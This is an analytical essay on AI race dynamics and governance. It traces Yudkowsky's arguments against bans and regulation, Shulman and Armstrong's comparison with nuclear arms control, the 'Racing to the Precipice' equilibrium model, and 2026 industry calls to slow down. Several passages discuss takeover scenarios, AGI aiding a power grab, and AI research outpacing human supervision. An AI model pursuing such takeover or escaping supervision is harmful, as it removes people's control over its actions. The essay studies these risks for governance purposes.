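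Yudkowsky thought delay was dangerous, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose creating an AI takes a skill of 100 this year and two points less each year after that, while making it Friendly always takes 80. A project with a skill of 90 can build an AI five years from now and has more than enough skill to make it Friendly. If something stops that project and all the others like it, a group with a skill of 70 can build an AI fifteen years from now but lacks the skill to make it Friendly. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all.

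That conclusion depends on the second number staying at 80. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness from the intelligence needed to apply one. If researchers used the fifteen years to work out and publish a theory, a less skilled group might be able to apply it.

Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming time spent on the rest of the AI, so he thought a rival that ignored it would gain almost nothing. The exception was a world with enough computing power for projects to use directed evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection instead of designing them. There, Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" would finish first. He thought humanity might come through safely with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. If each project has a 5 per cent chance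 of cheating, for example, the chance that none of them does is 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

AI companies in 2026 train their systems instead of writing them by hand, which is closer to the exception than to the case he thought more likely. But the most capable systems still take more money and specialists than a lone hacker has, so the resources needed to build one have not yet fallen as far as he feared.

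### Against a ban and against regulation

Joy had written in 2000 that "we" should relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough for the word to mean anything. He argued that if "we" could decide not to develop AI, "we" could more easily decide to end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computers should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might ban AI. Computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had not complied, then of smaller factions, and finally of one person in a basement.

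He accepted that an imperfect ban can be worthwhile when the aim is to keep a technology rare. A ban on human cloning, for example, might work even if a few people broke it. But he thought a technology like AI could transform the world even if only one group developed it, so a ban would have to stop everyone.

Yudkowsky also thought fear made people bad at comparing risks. Someone might reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger but otherwise a 90 per cent risk of extinction. The second plan's total risk is about 86 per cent.

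In 2001 he expected that if governments outlawed AI research, or the public merely came to see it as irresponsible, the leading project would belong to a "fringe group, rogue state, or some other social faction" that cared much less about Friendliness. Three years later he told people to stop worrying about al-Qaeda's programmers. These positions are compatible because he expected ordinary researchers to finish first only if they were free to compete. But his case against a ban depended on the kind of people he later called a distraction. In 2001 he mainly feared that they would be careless about Friendliness, not that they would want to kill anyone.

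He rejected regulation for different reasons. He believed that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. A committee would make these researchers follow whatever rules it found plausible, probably something like Asimov's laws with a guarantee that no machine could override them. A review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board.

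Yudkowsky also saw no way to write a law that a court could enforce and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into parts that work independently. The law could force a programmer who doesn't understand the idea to write code that looks modular, but the code probably wouldn't be modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

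These are good objections to a law meant to define Friendliness. They are weaker against a law meant only to slow everyone down, because a regulator who knows nothing about AI goals can still check whether a company waited six months. Yudkowsky's own history also gives reason to doubt his faith in the brightest researchers. By his later account, he was planning to build an AI himself in those years and had not yet seen that he might fail.

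Yudkowsky recommended what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology one wanted to arrive first and helping to develop it. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to impose it, whereas every extra researcher or donation helps a project a little. The Singularity Institute had started its own Friendly AI project for this reason, which added another competitor to the race, and it also tried to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas. The advice benefited the Institute, since Yudkowsky named support for the Institute as one of the most effective ways for readers to help.

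### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

Others had argued similarly that regulation would fail because if one country restricted AI, another would go ahead. They pointed to the world's failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, examined how far that comparison holds in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), and developed the argument with Stuart Armstrong two years later.

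Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed to three differences. The first was the value of a small lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country a few years behind could still catch up. If an intelligence explosion compressed many generations of technology into a few months, a country months behind might face weapons it could not resist, and the leader might be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to hurry, whether they wanted to dominate others or only feared being dominated.

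The second difference was that building an AI might itself be dangerous. Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. The whole world would share the risk of an AI accident, while the benefits of finishing first would go mostly to the winner. Each country would then take more risk than is good for all of them together.

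Shulman and Armstrong argued that moving faster would make AI projects less safe. A project with more computing power can run its AIs faster or make more copies of them, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise the work closely. They also expected governments that underestimated the danger, or didn't care about it, to be the most willing to take risks and so the most likely to get ahead in the race.

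The third difference was that cheating would be harder to catch. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research might need only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every country that signed a treaty. Punishment might also come too late, since a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore it.

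So countries would have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach. Shulman and Armstrong did not rule one out, and suggested that the first advanced AI systems, if they caused no catastrophe themselves, might help their owners enforce safety rules on everyone else. That would let the world go slowly afterwards, but it would also give the owners enormous power, and Shulman and Armstrong listed permanent totalitarian rule among the possible results.

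Their paper was about governments. One reader asked whether a race between corporations also deserved attention, and suggested that "big blue", a nickname for IBM, might destroy humanity.

### A mathematical model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a simple model. Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has five quantities:

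- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which falls at random anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Whether that AI is safe then depends only on the winner's level of precautions, *s*. It works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

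A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If *µ*, the largest possible difference in capability between teams, is 1, that is enough to make up for any gap, so taking risks can greatly improve a team's chance of winning. If *µ* is 10, it makes up for only a tenth of the largest gap, and the most capable team will usually win however reckless the others are.

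Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They solved the model for three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own capability; and every team knows every team's capability.

The calculation is shortest when nobody knows anything. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*:

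- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains the difference, *se*, each time this changes the result. The expected gain is *dse*/*µ*.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by *d*. The expected loss is *d*/*n*.

The team cuts its precautions until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

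For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of two thirds, so its average safety is one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety equal to its lead, because if it were any safer, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

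The paper's formulas give these results for this case and three others:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk falls when capability matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

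Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, chooses a moderate level of safety, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. The level of enmity between teams determines whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own capability or everyone's.

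The paper recommends building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, merging projects and choosing research methods in which taking risks brings little advantage. It is more cautious about secrecy, which may lower the risk when teams are very hostile to each other but also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

In the model, human conflict can cause accidents even though none of the builders wants a disaster. In the earlier calculation with two chances, the chance of specifying an AI's goals correctly depended only on how hard the problem was. Here the builders choose their level of safety, and they choose a lower one when they fear or dislike each other. Making peace between them could therefore prevent accidents, even if nobody got better at specifying goals.

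Safety is also easier to achieve in the model than the Institute thought it was. In the model, any team can be completely safe if it is willing to work more slowly. But Karnofsky doubted that even a carefully checked design would be safe, and Yudkowsky thought a careful team could fail without knowing it. If nobody knows how to specify an AI's goals, ending the race helps only by giving people time to find out.

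Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast corresponds to a high *µ*, since he expected Friendliness to slow a project down only slightly. On that assumption the race was not very dangerous, and it made sense for the Institute to enter it. His later view that Friendliness was much harder makes a lower *µ* more plausible, and the case for entering then looks weaker. If a third team joins two others at an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, and nobody knows any team's capability, the risk rises from zero to 33 per cent. The Institute could answer that it would never have cut its own precautions, but a team that refuses to cut them is less likely to win.

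### How the emphasis on error shaped research

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued against relying on a global treaty, mainly because AI offered such large benefits, and such an advantage over competitors, that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. The Institute therefore concentrated on designing AIs with stable, benevolent goals. Its list of useful research also included computer emulations of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions, among them ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race.

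Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy had the same priorities in their long survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They acknowledged that AGI might give the groups that controlled it overwhelming military, economic or political power, and that it could help them plan a takeover, but they set those dangers aside to focus on AIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well.

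The survey still covers politics, but as a means of preventing accidents. It divides the proposals into actions by society, external restraints on an AI, and safe internal design. The actions by society include regulating research, giving it up, and merging people with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered regulation one of the most promising medium-term approaches, although the Institute had rejected it in 2001. They also stressed that a complete plan has to make nearly all AIs safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing serious damage.

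That requirement is hard to meet without governments, which is why critics, including Hibbard in 2003, thought the Institute's priorities were wrong. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* adds that powerful countries would be very naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. It predicts that the American military would eventually confiscate a leading project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. On that view, a researcher who perfects a safe design also has to persuade a government to use it, and the government will be thinking about its rivals.

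The Institute's researchers did not ignore the politics of AI. Shulman wrote about arms control while he was there, the 2010 paper cites that work, and the 2013 model is mostly about rivalry. But they mostly asked how rivalry might lead to an accident, and gave much less attention to what the winner would do with an AI that worked. Shulman and Armstrong's reason was that an accident could kill everyone and so prevent future generations from existing. Someone who expects builders to solve the technical problem would focus more on how the winner would use the AI.

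### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of such research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

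The statement's signatories want governments to have the means to slow AI development if they need to, but are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI agreed development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on tools, including the ability to slow AI down.

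According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Yudkowsky had used the same premise in 2001 to argue that nobody could stop AI and that careful people should try to build it first, but the signatories argued for a way of slowing down together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao's position is close to that of Armstrong and colleagues, who suggested that teams might agree to take more precautions than any of them would choose alone.

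The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

On 12 September the leaders of the four biggest AI companies went further and endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had published an essay that day calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Two days later Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow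 AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

Outside evaluators could show companies how careful their rivals are being, which no team in the 2013 model can observe. A company that can see its rivals keeping their precautions has less reason to drop its own. But evaluators might also reveal how capable each company is, and in the model that information makes the race more dangerous. They would need to report on safety without revealing how close each company is to its next breakthrough, which may be difficult.

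### Whether countries could agree

An agreement between American companies would not bind China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. Their argument is a more specific form of Yudkowsky's warning that a ban would benefit those who ignored it.

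Their objection is strongest if inspectors can't detect cheating. Ben Harack is more hopeful about detection than Shulman and Armstrong were. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), he describes workable ways to check some kinds of agreement, though he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Research now could make later agreements cheaper to check and less of a threat to each country's secrets. But as an article in War on the Rocks points out, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

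In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

Yudkowsky now supports something close to the relinquishment he once rejected. The website for his 2025 book with Soares hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which countries would act together to prevent the creation of superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) describes a proposal, based on MIRI's research, for an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher acknowledges that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

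In 2001 he expected careful researchers to succeed, so handing their lead to a rogue state looked disastrous. On his 2004 argument, it makes no difference whether the researchers or the rogue state finish first while neither knows how to specify an AI's goal. A ban would then lose little by holding back the careful researchers, and it would gain time even if somebody eventually broke it.

His old worry about computing power still applies. A ban on large-scale training works only while building a dangerous AI requires it, and better methods may let people build one with fewer computers. Restricting research could delay that, but probably not forever, so someone would have to learn how to make a superintelligence Friendly before the ban stopped working.
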